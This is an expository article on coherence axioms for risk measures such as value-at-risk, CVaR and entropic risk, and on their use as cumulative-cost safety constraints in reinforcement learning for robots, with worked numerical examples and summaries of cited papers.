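# Coherence axioms for risk measures, and the case against value-at-risk as a safety constraint

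## Cumulative cost and the numbers used to cap it

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. Banks use such numbers to work out how much capital to hold against possible losses, and engineers use them to judge whether a machine is safe enough to run. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four conditions that any sensible risk measure should meet, and called measures that meet all four "coherent". Value-at-risk, which bank regulators had already written into their rules, does not meet one of these conditions.

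The same choice of number comes up in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designer can attach a cost to dangerous behaviour and limit the total the agent may run up. But nobody knows the cost of a run in advance, so the designer has to decide which number to limit.

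### The constrained decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Step t brings a reward and also a safety cost c_t. Over one episode, meaning one run from start to finish, the safety costs add up to the cumulative cost

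C = c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less; γ = 1 means no discounting. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep C within a budget d.

"Within" is hard to define because C is a random variable. The same policy can finish one episode with zero cost and wreck the robot in the next. Researchers also define C differently. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) discounts the costs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains the undiscounted total and counts a cost whenever the robot comes closer to an obstacle than a set danger threshold.

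The classical version of the problem caps the mean, E[C] ≤ d. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) set d = 25 for their Safety-Gymnasium benchmark tests. A policy that has zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the remaining one has a mean of 25, so it passes. Keswani and colleagues object that averaging hides rare catastrophes in this way. They derive that if costs are never negative and the mean is at most d, the average over the worst 5% of episodes can still be as high as 20d. With d = 25 that is 500, which is exactly the average for this policy.

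Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls it "generally ridiculous" to ask that a safety constraint hold only on average. He accepts expectations when the concern is long-run operation and the ups and downs can safely cancel out. That covers a warehouse robot that sometimes scuffs a box, but not one that sometimes hits a person.

McCarthy and colleagues use a small grid world in which the difference decides the route. The short path to the goal earns more reward and costs less on average, but there is a small probability that a guard appears and the cost far exceeds the limit. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considers only averages takes the short path. Capping the tail does not guarantee that an agent learns to take the long one. When they trained an existing risk-averse algorithm on this maze with a rarely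 appearing guard, it got stuck and took neither path. They attribute this to overly cautious exploration and an overestimate of the long path's cost.

At the other extreme, the designer can cap the worst case, the smallest number that C never exceeds. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) observe in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Rockafellar similarly notes that there may be no building design that guarantees compliance against storms, floods and earthquakes, which leaves the designer with no admissible choice. The cap also gives a one-in-a-billion outcome the same weight as a likely one, and an agent that learns from samples cannot confirm that it meets the cap, since an outcome it has never sampled may still be possible.

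### Value-at-risk and the chance constraint

Between the mean and the worst case lie the quantiles. Fix a level α close to 1, say 0.95. The value-at-risk of C at that level is the smallest number that C stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(C) = min{t : P(C ≤ t) ≥ α}.

The constraint VaR_α(C) ≤ d allows exactly the same policies as the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ 1−α, which at α = 0.95 lets no more than one episode in twenty exceed the budget d. The chance constraint is equivalent to P(C ≤ d) ≥ α. If it holds, d is one of the numbers over which the definition above takes its minimum, so VaR_α(C) ≤ d. Conversely, if VaR_α(C) ≤ d, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ P(C ≤ VaR_α(C)) ≥ α.

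With d = 0 and a cost of 1 for each visit to a forbidden state, the constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters one during an episode. Majumdar and Pavone think chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as a collision. They object to using them for costs that vary in size, because how far the cost exceeds d has no effect on whether the constraint holds.

### Conditional value-at-risk

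Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does reflect the overshoot, because it is the average cost over the worst 1−α share of outcomes. If many episodes have the same cost at the boundary of that share, only enough of their probability counts to bring the total to 1−α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, handle this by defining a tail distribution whose distribution function at z is 0 for z < VaR_α(C) and (P(C ≤ z) − α)/(1−α) for z ≥ VaR_α(C). CVaR is the mean of that distribution.

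A second formula averages the quantiles above α:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/(1−α)) ∫_α^1 VaR_u(C) du.

A third turns CVaR into the answer to a minimisation problem, where (x)+ stands for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[(C−t)+]/(1−α) }.

The tail mean and the quantile integral agree because the mean of any distribution equals the integral of its quantiles over all levels v from 0 to 1. The tail distribution is the top 1−α of the distribution of C, rescaled to have total probability 1, so its quantile at level v is the quantile of C at level α + v(1−α). Substituting u = α + v(1−α) turns the mean of the tail distribution into the quantile integral.

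Let g(t) be the expression in braces in the minimisation formula. As t increases, the first term grows at rate 1 and the expected excess E[(C−t)+] shrinks at rate P(C > t), so g has slope 1 − P(C > t)/(1−α). The slope is negative while P(C > t) is greater than 1−α, and zero or positive from VaR_α(C) onwards, so g is minimised at t = VaR_α(C). There, only the quantiles above level α contribute to the expected excess, which equals the integral of VaR_u(C) − VaR_α(C) over u from α to 1. Dividing this by 1−α and adding VaR_α(C) gives the quantile integral.

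Rockafellar and Uryasev prove the minimisation formula for every cost distribution with a finite mean, including those that put positive probability on single values. An algorithm can use the formula without finding the quantile first. CVaR_α(C) ≤ d holds exactly when some t gives t + E[(C−t)+]/(1−α) ≤ d, so the algorithm can adjust the policy and t together. When the cost is a convex function of the decision, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's setting, this joint search is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. The cumulative cost of a neural-network policy is rarely convex in the network's weights, so a safe-learning algorithm can use the formula but loses that guarantee.

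### One hazard, four numbers

Take a policy with a single hazard. With probability 4% an episode costs 100, and otherwise it costs nothing. Set α = 0.95.

The mean is 4 and the worst case is 100. Value-at-risk at the 95% level is 0, because 96% of episodes cost nothing. CVaR averages the worst 5% of episodes, which are the 4% in which the hazard occurs and another 1% in which nothing happens, so it is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0)/0.05 = 80. The quantile jumps from 0 to 100 at level 0.96, so the quantile integral also gives 100 × 0.04/0.05 = 80. In the minimisation formula, g(t) = 80 + 0.2t for t between 0 and 100, and g rises steeply as t goes below 0. The minimum is therefore 80, reached when t equals the value-at-risk, 0.

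With a budget of 25, this policy passes under the mean and value-at-risk but fails under the other two. We can also find how likely the hazard can become, with the damage still at 100, before each cap rules the policy out.

| Number capped | Value for the 4% hazard | Highest hazard probability allowed when d = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 25% |
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 80 | 1.25% |
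| Worst case | 100 | 0% |

Keswani and colleagues and McCarthy and colleagues both use a common shortcut, writing CVaR as the conditional average E[C | C ≥ VaR_α(C)]. This is correct when costs vary continuously, but in this example value-at-risk is 0 and every episode satisfies C ≥ 0, so the formula gives the plain mean of 4. Averaging only the costs strictly above value-at-risk gives 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that neither of these conditional averages is coherent in general, whereas CVaR is. The problem is an ordinary one for safety costs, which are often discrete because they count incidents. It doesn't affect the cost estimates in either algorithm, because both average the upper quantiles.

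### Signs and levels

Throughout, C is a cost, so larger values are worse, and α is close to 1, so the tail has probability 1−α. Many papers use different conventions. For example, *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses returns, where larger values are better. The bad tail is then the lower one, a safety limit is a minimum instead of a maximum, and the inequality in the subadditivity axiom reverses.

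The level causes more trouble, because the notation doesn't show which convention a paper uses. Majumdar and Pavone use α for the tail share itself, so their CVaR at 0.05 is CVaR at 0.95 here. Putting 0.05 into a formula that expects 0.95 gives an average over the worst 95% of episodes, which for the single hazard is about 4.2 instead of 80. McCarthy and colleagues use α for the tail share in one equation and for its complement two equations later. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, define everything with α near 1 but print a quantile integral that runs from 0 to α. Under their own definitions, that integral averages the lowest-cost episodes, so the hazard scores 0.

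### From bank capital to robots

Artzner and colleagues examined the rules that exchanges and regulators used to set margins and capital for financial positions, including quantile methods, and asked what conditions a sensible capital requirement should satisfy. Put in terms of costs, their axioms require that a cost at least as high as another in every outcome never counts as less risky, that adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount, that doubling a cost doubles its risk, and that the combined risk of two costs never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Banking rules eventually moved in the same direction. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

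Majumdar and Pavone applied the axioms to robotics by imagining a regulator, the Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot can be deployed, its owner must put down a deposit large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover whatever costs the robot incurs, from fuel to crashes. The risk measure is the size of this deposit. A risk-neutral agency asks for the mean cost, a very cautious one asks for the worst case, and the axioms are conditions on how a reasonable agency sets the deposit. For the single hazard, a 4% chance of 100 in damage, the deposit would be 4 under the mean, 0 under value-at-risk at 0.95, 80 under conditional value-at-risk at 0.95, and 100 under the worst case. An agency that used value-at-risk at 0.95 would therefore let the owner deploy this robot with no deposit.

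The deposit story assumes that costs are in money, as Majumdar and Pavone state openly, but safety costs in reinforcement learning usually aren't. In the navigation example above, the cost signals that the robot came too close to something, and nobody can pay a deposit in near misses. The nearest equivalent is the budget d, where a policy is acceptable if the deposit it would require is at most d. An axiom that is obvious for dollars may need a separate argument for near misses, and that argument may be stronger for some axioms than for others.

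Researchers in the field now routinely cite coherence as a reason to choose CVaR, often in a sentence or two. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply CVaR to the cumulative cost in planning for agents that only partly observe their surroundings. Their reason is that costs accumulate over time and a risk measure should not penalise diversification across random outcomes. They also criticise the only earlier work on their problem, which Indelman co-wrote, for using value-at-risk. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, consider only coherent measures and choose CVaR among them because it can distinguish between tail events.

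Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, still regard a value-at-risk constraint on cumulative cost as the natural way to impose safety. They describe CVaR as a conservative bound on value-at-risk that people in finance favour because it is tractable. They found that CVaR-based estimates of the constraint break down when violations are rare, while their own estimate, which uses an inequality to bound a tail probability from the mean and variance, stays stable.

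## Monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity

Value-at-risk, the mean, the worst case and CVaR all satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, three of the four axioms that Artzner and colleagues proposed. These three axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one of those measures to another, but they do rule out some other scores that engineers use, such as the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Monotonicity is hard to dispute. Positive homogeneity is the most contested of the three, and a large branch of the theory drops it.

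### Monotonicity

A risk measure is monotone if ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′) whenever C is no larger than C′ in every outcome. In banking terms, a position that always loses at least as much as another needs at least as much capital. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the axiom with two robot cars. If the first incurs lower costs than the second in both sunshine and rain, a certification agency can't reasonably require a larger deposit for the first. For a cap on cumulative cost, monotonicity guarantees that if one policy meets the cap, any policy with a lower cost in every outcome also meets it.

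Many roboticists score a controller by its mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, a measure that violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances, with the multiple set to 1.

| Controller | Cost under each disturbance | Mean | Variance | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Second | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

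The first controller has a lower loss than the second under one disturbance and the same loss under the other three, yet it gets the worse score. A cap of 3.5 on the score would reject the first controller and accept the second.

This happens because variance penalizes costs below the mean as well as costs above it. If the cost of one outcome rises slightly, the mean rises in proportion to that outcome's probability. The variance changes by the same amount times twice the outcome's signed distance from the mean, so it falls when the outcome is below the mean. If k is the weight on the variance, the two effects cancel for an outcome 1/(2k) below the mean, and a slight increase in the cost of any outcome lower than that improves the score. With k = 1 the threshold is half a unit below the mean, and the first controller's lowest-cost outcome is 1.5 units below it.

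Large costs make the problem worse, because variance grows with their square. The single hazard from before costs 100 in 4% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 4 and its variance is 384, so it scores 388 with k = 1. A policy that costs 100 in every episode has no variance and scores 100. An agent that trains under such a cap can therefore meet it by raising costs in its lowest-cost episodes. If the costly behaviour also earns reward, as cutting close to obstacles often does, the agent has a further incentive to raise them.

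Using the standard deviation in place of the variance doesn't help. Cantelli's inequality, after which Tangri and Calliess named their algorithm, bounds value-at-risk at 0.95 from above by the mean plus about 4.36 standard deviations. This bound is 254 for a policy that does damage of 100 in 80% of episodes and none in the rest, and 100 for a policy that does damage of 100 in every episode. Any policy whose bound is within the cap satisfies the chance constraint, because its true value-at-risk is no higher than the bound. But a cap between 100 and 254 rejects the first policy and accepts the second, which is worse.

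Monotonicity is defined by comparing two costs outcome by outcome, but the outcomes of two policies rarely match up. If one robot turns left and another turns right, they meet different pedestrians. A law-invariant risk measure depends only on the probability distribution of the cost, so a designer can apply the axiom by comparing the two distributions of episode costs. Suppose that, for every cost level x, the first policy is no more likely than the second to exceed x. Both costs can then be generated from one random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, by giving each policy the u-quantile of its own cost distribution. This leaves both distributions unchanged and makes the first policy's cost no larger than the second's in every outcome, so monotonicity applies.

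### Translation invariance

A risk measure is translation invariant if a fixed cost c, added to every outcome, raises the risk by exactly c:

ρ(C + c) = ρ(C) + c.

The original justification comes from capital requirements. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk of a position as the smallest amount of money that makes it acceptable to a supervisor. For costs, this means choosing a set of acceptable costs and letting ρ(C) be the smallest m for which C − m is in the set. Such a measure is translation invariant, because cancelling a sure extra cost of c takes exactly c more. It is also monotone if every cost lower than an acceptable one is acceptable. Conversely, every measure with these two properties comes from such a set, namely the set of costs with ρ(C) ≤ 0.

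Value-at-risk fits this scheme. If a cost is acceptable when it is positive with probability at most 1−α, then the smallest amount to subtract to make it acceptable is its α-quantile. More generally, ρ(C) ≤ d is equivalent to ρ(C − d) ≤ 0. The risk is in the same units as the cost and the budget, and a designer can change the budget without changing the definition of an acceptable cost.

Majumdar and Pavone's summary table lists law invariance as the only axiom that mean-variance satisfies. This is a mistake. A fixed cost c raises the mean by c and leaves the variance alone, so

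E[C + c] + k Var(C + c) = E[C] + k Var(C) + c,

and mean-variance is translation invariant. It does fail the other axioms on their list. Doubling a cost doubles its mean but quadruples its variance, which breaks positive homogeneity. The same example, read as adding a cost to itself, breaks subadditivity. It also breaks comonotone additivity, the rule that the risks of two costs which rise and fall together simply add up.

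The expected value of a loss function breaks translation invariance. Föllmer and Weber score a position by E[ℓ(C)], where ℓ is an increasing convex function. Let ℓ(x) be x² for positive x and 0 otherwise. The single hazard then scores 0.04 × 100² = 400. With a sure cost of 10 on top, the score is 0.04 × 110² + 0.96 × 10² = 580. The extra 10 raises the score by 180, and it would raise a different policy's score by a different amount.

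Föllmer and Weber fix this with an acceptance set. The set contains every cost whose expected loss is at most some threshold, and the risk is the smallest m that brings E[ℓ(C − m)] down to that threshold. If the threshold is 4, the hazard has a risk of 90, because 0.04 × 10² = 4. Adding the sure cost of 10 raises the risk to 100. A designer with one fixed budget d could instead cap E[ℓ(C − d)] at the threshold, which allows the same policies as capping the risk at d. Translation invariance becomes useful when the budget changes, which it does throughout an episode.

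Suppose that by step t the agent has already incurred a discounted cost s. Let R be the cost still to come, discounted from step t onwards, so that C = s + γ^t R. Since s is now a known number, the risk of the total is s + ρ(γ^t R), and the cap holds if

ρ(γ^t R) ≤ d − s.

Translation invariance lets the agent subtract the discounted cost s it has already incurred from the budget d and compare the result with the risk of the remaining cost. If the measure is also positively homogeneous, the condition becomes ρ(R) ≤ (d − s)/γ^t, where R is the cost from step t onward, discounted to step t. The right-hand side is then all the agent needs to know about past costs. With a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 10 at step 0 has 15/0.99, or about 15.2, left at step 1.

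Without positive homogeneity, the agent also has to keep track of the discount factor γ^t. The survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) adds a running total and a discount factor to the state so that the agent can optimise a risk measure of the whole discounted sum. Tracking these quantities does not settle whether the agent should reassess its risk at step t or keep the assessment it made at the start.

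Translation invariance also implies that, if a cost of zero has zero risk, a certain total cost of 10 has ten times the risk of a certain total of 1. This assumption is right for dollars in a deposit, but less clearly right for near misses or wear on a joint, where the tenth unit may do more harm than the first. A designer who thinks it does has to build the extra harm into the costs.

### Positive homogeneity

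A risk measure is positively homogeneous if ρ(λC) = λρ(C) for every λ ≥ 0. Majumdar and Pavone justify this as a change of units. If a robot's owner counts costs in cents instead of dollars, the deposit should be the same sum of money, so the number should be 100 times as large. Value-at-risk and CVaR satisfy the axiom because quantiles scale with the cost. Majumdar and Pavone think all three axioms should arguably hold in any robotics application.

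In safe reinforcement learning, the units of cost are usually arbitrary. A designer may assign a collision a cost of 1 or 100, and training code often rescales costs to keep learning stable. If ρ is positively homogeneous, multiplying the cost C and the budget d by the same λ > 0 doesn't change which policies are allowed, because ρ(λC) ≤ λd is equivalent to ρ(C) ≤ d.

Positive homogeneity also lets the discount factor move outside the risk measure, ρ(γC) = γρ(C). Standard algorithms compute the value of a state from the discounted values of the states that may follow it. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, list three properties of the mean that make this possible: positive homogeneity, monotonicity and the tower property, which says that averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average.

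### The entropic risk measure

The best-known measure without positive homogeneity is the entropic risk measure,

ρ_β(C) = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)], with β > 0.

The exponential gives large costs extra weight in the average, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of cost. For small β the measure is close to E[C] + (β/2) Var(C). It approaches the mean as β goes to 0 and the worst case as β grows.

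Unlike mean-variance, the entropic risk measure is monotone, because the exponential and the logarithm are both increasing functions. It is also translation invariant, because a fixed cost c multiplies exp(βC) by exp(βc) in every outcome, and the logarithm turns this factor into an addition of c. Economists call its value a certainty equivalent, the sure cost that someone with an exponential utility function would find exactly as bad as the random one. Föllmer and Weber cite a 1931 result of Bruno de Finetti which implies that the entropic measures, with the mean as a limiting case, are the only monotone and translation-invariant measures that are also certainty equivalents.

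For the single hazard and β = 0.05, the expectation inside the logarithm is 0.96 + 0.04 × e⁵ = 6.90, which gives a risk of 38.6. If the designer records the damage as 1 instead of 100 and leaves β alone, the risk becomes 0.041, or 4.1 in the old units, barely above the mean of 4. With a budget of 25, or 0.25 in the new units, the change of units makes a policy that failed the cap pass it, even though the robot behaves exactly as before.

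Changing units can also reverse the preference between two policies. In the original units, the hazard's entropic risk is 38.6, so a policy that always costs 20 is preferable. In the new units, the hazard's risk is 0.041 and the sure cost is 0.2, so the hazard is preferable. Hau and colleagues describe the same reversal between dollars and cents, and say that practitioners rarely use the entropic measure because of it.

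Discounting is also a change of scale, so it interferes with the measure too. Multiplying and dividing by γ gives

ρ_β(γC) = (1/β) log E[exp(βγC)] = γ × (1/(βγ)) log E[exp(βγC)] = γ ρ_βγ(C).

The discount factor γ can be factored out of the risk measure, but this shrinks β to βγ inside it. After t steps the effective risk aversion is βγ^t, which halves about every 69 steps when γ = 0.99. The table below shows the risk of the same hazard for an agent that meets it at different steps.

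| Step at which the agent meets the hazard | Effective β | Risk of the hazard, measured at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 38.6 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 5.6 |

An agent that would refuse the hazard at the start of an episode may accept it later. Hau and colleagues used the identity to define a value function whose risk level falls over time in this way, which let them compute optimal policies step by step. These policies depend on the time as well as the state. In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that stops depending on time after a fixed number of steps. For a given discount factor, a policy that never depends on time is optimal if β is close enough to 0.

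Whether the fading is a defect depends on what the discount factor is for. If a collision at step 200 matters less than one at step 0, an agent that worries mostly about large stakes should worry less about it. But designers often choose γ only because it makes learning easier, even though a collision at step 200 does just as much harm. The agent then becomes less cautious over time for a reason unrelated to safety. One remedy is to stop discounting. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) proves that if the process is transient, which roughly means that every run eventually ends, a policy that doesn't depend on time optimises the entropic risk of the undiscounted total. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) instead applies a risk measure again at every step.

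The scale of the costs also determines how hard the measure is to learn. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, apply the entropic measure at each step, with rewards between 0 and 1, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ). They prove that the number of samples an algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as exp(β/(1−γ)), where the exponent is β times the largest possible total. They also prove that the number their own algorithm needs grows like exp(2β/(1−γ)). With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the two exponentials are about 148 and 22,000. With β = 0.5 and the same γ, the smaller one is above 10²¹.

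### Units, stakes and convex risk measures

The argument from units is weaker than it seems, because the entropic measure's parameter β also has units, one over cost. A user who changes the unit of cost can safely do so by converting β to match. Having to do this is no more a sign of incoherence than having to convert a speed limit when switching to miles per hour. If the designer records the damage as 1 and multiplies β by 100, the risk is 0.386, which is the old answer in the new units.

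Positive homogeneity also applies when the stakes change, so that the units stay the same but the damage really is 100 times as large. Föllmer and Schied (2002) objected to the axiom on this ground in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*. They argued that the risk of a position might grow faster than its size, because a very large position can bring a liquidity risk that a small one doesn't have, in that the holder may be unable to sell it quickly at a fair price. Föllmer and Weber add that the axiom makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large, which they call questionable.

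Safety costs have similar thresholds. A fault that stops one delivery robot in a hospital leads to a repair bill, but a fault that stops all of them at once may leave patients without medicine, and the total harm is then greater than the harm from one stopped robot multiplied by the number of robots.

CVaR and entropic risk differ sharply in how they trade probability against damage. For a hazard that causes damage L with probability p of at most 5%, CVaR at 0.95 is pL/0.05, so a budget of d = 25 allows p up to 1.25/L. With the same budget, an entropic cap with β = 0.05 allows p up to (e^(βd) − 1)/(e^(βL) − 1).

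| Damage L | Highest p allowed by CVaR at 0.95 | Highest p allowed by entropic risk, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 1.25% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.625% | 0.011% |

When the damage doubles from 100 to 200, the probability that CVaR allows halves, while the probability that the entropic measure allows falls by a factor of about 150. Someone who thinks large, concentrated damages deserve more than proportional weight will prefer the entropic measure's percentages at the bottom of the table. At the top, however, the same measure allows a damage of 50 in more than a fifth of episodes. The choice of β sets the size of damage at which the entropic measure changes from lenient to strict, and a designer who can't specify that size has a good reason to prefer a measure without such a scale.

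Designers could also keep a positively homogeneous measure and assign more than double the cost to double the damage. This works when all of the damage happens in one event, but less well when it builds up over an episode. The cumulative cost is a sum over steps, so each step's cost would have to depend on all the earlier damage. Majumdar and Pavone also warn that shaping the cost function to express risk aversion can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour.

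A convex risk measure is the standard way to drop positive homogeneity. It is monotone, translation invariant and convex, which means that

ρ(λC + (1−λ)C′) ≤ λρ(C) + (1−λ)ρ(C′) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The average on the left is taken outcome by outcome, like the loss on a portfolio that holds some of each asset. Three groups, including Föllmer and Schied, independently proposed the definition around 2000. Föllmer and Weber further justify it by noting that if a regulator accepts a position whenever its expected utility is high enough, and the utility function is strictly concave, the resulting risk measure is convex but never coherent.

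Föllmer and Weber also note that for a monotone and translation-invariant measure, any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third. This is easy to check if a cost of zero has zero risk. Homogeneity and subadditivity give convexity, because subadditivity splits λC + (1−λ)C′ into its two parts and homogeneity pulls out λ and 1−λ. Homogeneity and convexity give subadditivity, because C + C′ is twice the average of C and C′. In the third case, convexity with C′ = 0 gives ρ(λC) ≥ λρ(C) for every λ ≥ 1, and subadditivity gives ρ(nC) ≤ nρ(C) for every whole number n. Together these imply ρ(λC) = λρ(C), which is homogeneity.

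A convex risk measure that gives large costs more than proportional weight therefore cannot be subadditive. Suppose two robots run the same software, and a fault costs 100 on each of them in the same 4% of episodes. The entropic risk with β = 0.05 is 38.6 for each robot alone and 135.6 for the pair, much more than the sum of 77.2. CVaR gives 80 for each and 160 for the pair. If the two faults were independent, the entropic risk of the pair would be exactly 77.2, because the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. The excess over 77.2 is a penalty for faults that always happen together, and a regulator may well want to include it.

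### Optimized certainty equivalents

CVaR and the entropic measure belong to one family, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced under the name optimized certainty equivalents. For costs, the definition is

ρ(C) = min over t of { t + E[v(C − t)] },

where v is a convex, non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0 and slope 1 at 0. The idea is to set aside a sure amount t and pay a penalty v on whatever is left over, choosing t to make the total as small as possible. All members of the family are convex risk measures. Different functions v produce familiar measures.

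| Penalty v(x) | Resulting measure | Value for the single hazard |
|---|---|---|
| (x)+/(1−α), α = 0.95 | CVaR | 80 |
| (e^(βx) − 1)/β, β = 0.05 | Entropic risk | 38.6 |
| x + x² for x ≥ −1/2, and −1/4 below | Mean plus variance, when no outcome is far below the mean | 94 |
| 0 for x ≤ 0, infinite above | Worst case | 100 |

The first row is the minimisation formula for CVaR. In the second row, setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives exp(βt) = E[exp(βC)]. The best t is therefore the entropic risk, and at that t the penalty averages to zero.

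The third row is a corrected version of mean-variance. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, list mean-variance as a member of the family, with a quadratic function that goes flat beyond a certain point. Without the flat part, v would start to rise again for very low costs, which is why mean-variance penalized good surprises. With the flat part, the measure equals mean plus variance only when no outcome lies more than half a unit below the mean. Under this measure, Majumdar and Pavone's two controllers tie at 3.375, and the single hazard scores 94 instead of 388.

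Few members of the family are positively homogeneous. Mortensen and Talebi cite a theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle on the members that are finite and strictly averse to risk. The coherent ones are exactly those whose penalty consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, with a slope a below 1 on the left and a slope b above 1 on the right. Such a penalty can be written as ax + (b − a)(x)+. Putting this into the definition and collecting terms gives

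ρ(C) = a E[C] + (1−a) CVaR_α(C), with 1−α = (1−a)/(b−a).

So within this family, positive homogeneity leaves only weighted averages of the mean and CVaR. With a = 0.5 and b = 10.5, the CVaR level is 0.95, and the single hazard scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 80 = 42.

Mortensen and Talebi also work out which members an agent can learn from samples when the measure is applied at each step. Apart from the plain mean, these are exactly the members whose penalty is finite everywhere. The worst case can't be learned. The proof compares an environment where an action always leads to a good state with one where the action has a tiny probability of leading to a bad state. The worst cases differ by a fixed amount, but any finite number of samples will look the same in both environments if the probability is small enough. For CVaR, the sample bound grows with the inverse square of the tail share 1−α, so it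 is 25 times as large at a level of 0.99 as at 0.95.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use this family of risk measures for safety constraints. They apply the measure to the cost of a single random step of the episode, chosen with probability (1−γ)γ^t for step t, rather than to the cumulative cost. For a fixed value of the inner variable, the constraint is then an ordinary expected sum of modified per-step costs, which any standard learning algorithm can handle. An outer loop adjusts the inner variable and the weight on the constraint.

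Lee and colleagues tested the method with CVaR on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, adding random noise to the agent's actions. The average cost over the last ten evaluation episodes was 0 on all four tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for an unconstrained agent. The reward was lower than the unconstrained agent's on the Button task (2.6 against 24.3) and higher on the Push task (2.4 against 0.9). Because the baseline had no constraint, these figures don't separate the effect of CVaR from the effect of having a constraint. However, the paper reports that none of the comparable constrained algorithms in the benchmark's published results reached zero cost.

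For costs of 0 or 1 per step, as in these navigation tasks, the per-step CVaR adds little to a cap on the mean. Let q be the discounted share of steps with a violation. The CVaR of the cost at a randomly chosen step is q/(1−α) as long as q is at most 1−α. A cap of c < 1 is then the same as q ≤ c(1−α), which caps the expected discounted number of violations with a smaller budget. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of steps in every episode has the same per-step CVaR as one that violates it at every step of one episode in a hundred, although the second policy's violations all fall in a few disastrous episodes. The per-step measure is better suited to quantities such as speed, where the limit applies at each moment. In the velocity tasks, Lee and colleagues found that the inner variable settled at the upper quantile of the agent's speeds, as the theory predicts.

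## Subadditivity, and how value-at-risk violates it

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′).

Subadditivity is the only coherence axiom that value-at-risk violates, and Föllmer and Weber prove the violation in a few lines. Two accidents can each have a probability of at most 1−α while the probability that at least one happens is greater than 1−α. If each accident costs 1, each cost has a value-at-risk of 0. The total cost is positive with probability greater than 1−α, so its value-at-risk is at least 1. Some families of costs, such as jointly normal ones, never cause this problem, but a cost that counts rare accidents is far from normal.

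The mean, the worst case and CVaR are all subadditive. For the mean, the two sides of the inequality are equal. For the worst case, the inequality holds because a sum can't exceed the sum of the two largest values. For CVaR, the minimisation formula gives a short proof. Let t and t′ be the numbers that attain the minimum for C and C′. In every outcome, the amount by which C + C′ exceeds t + t′ is at most the amount by which C exceeds t plus the amount by which C′ exceeds t′. Therefore

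CVaR_α(C + C′) ≤ t + t′ + E[(C + C′ − t − t′)+]/(1−α) ≤ CVaR_α(C) + CVaR_α(C′).

### Four reasons from finance

Artzner and colleagues summarized subadditivity as "a merger does not create extra risk" and gave four reasons for requiring it. Two of them concern ways to exploit rules that are not subadditive. If an exchange has such a margin rule, a trader can post less margin by holding two positions in separate accounts than by holding both in one. Under such a capital rule, a firm has a motive to split into two separately incorporated companies, which should worry the regulator.

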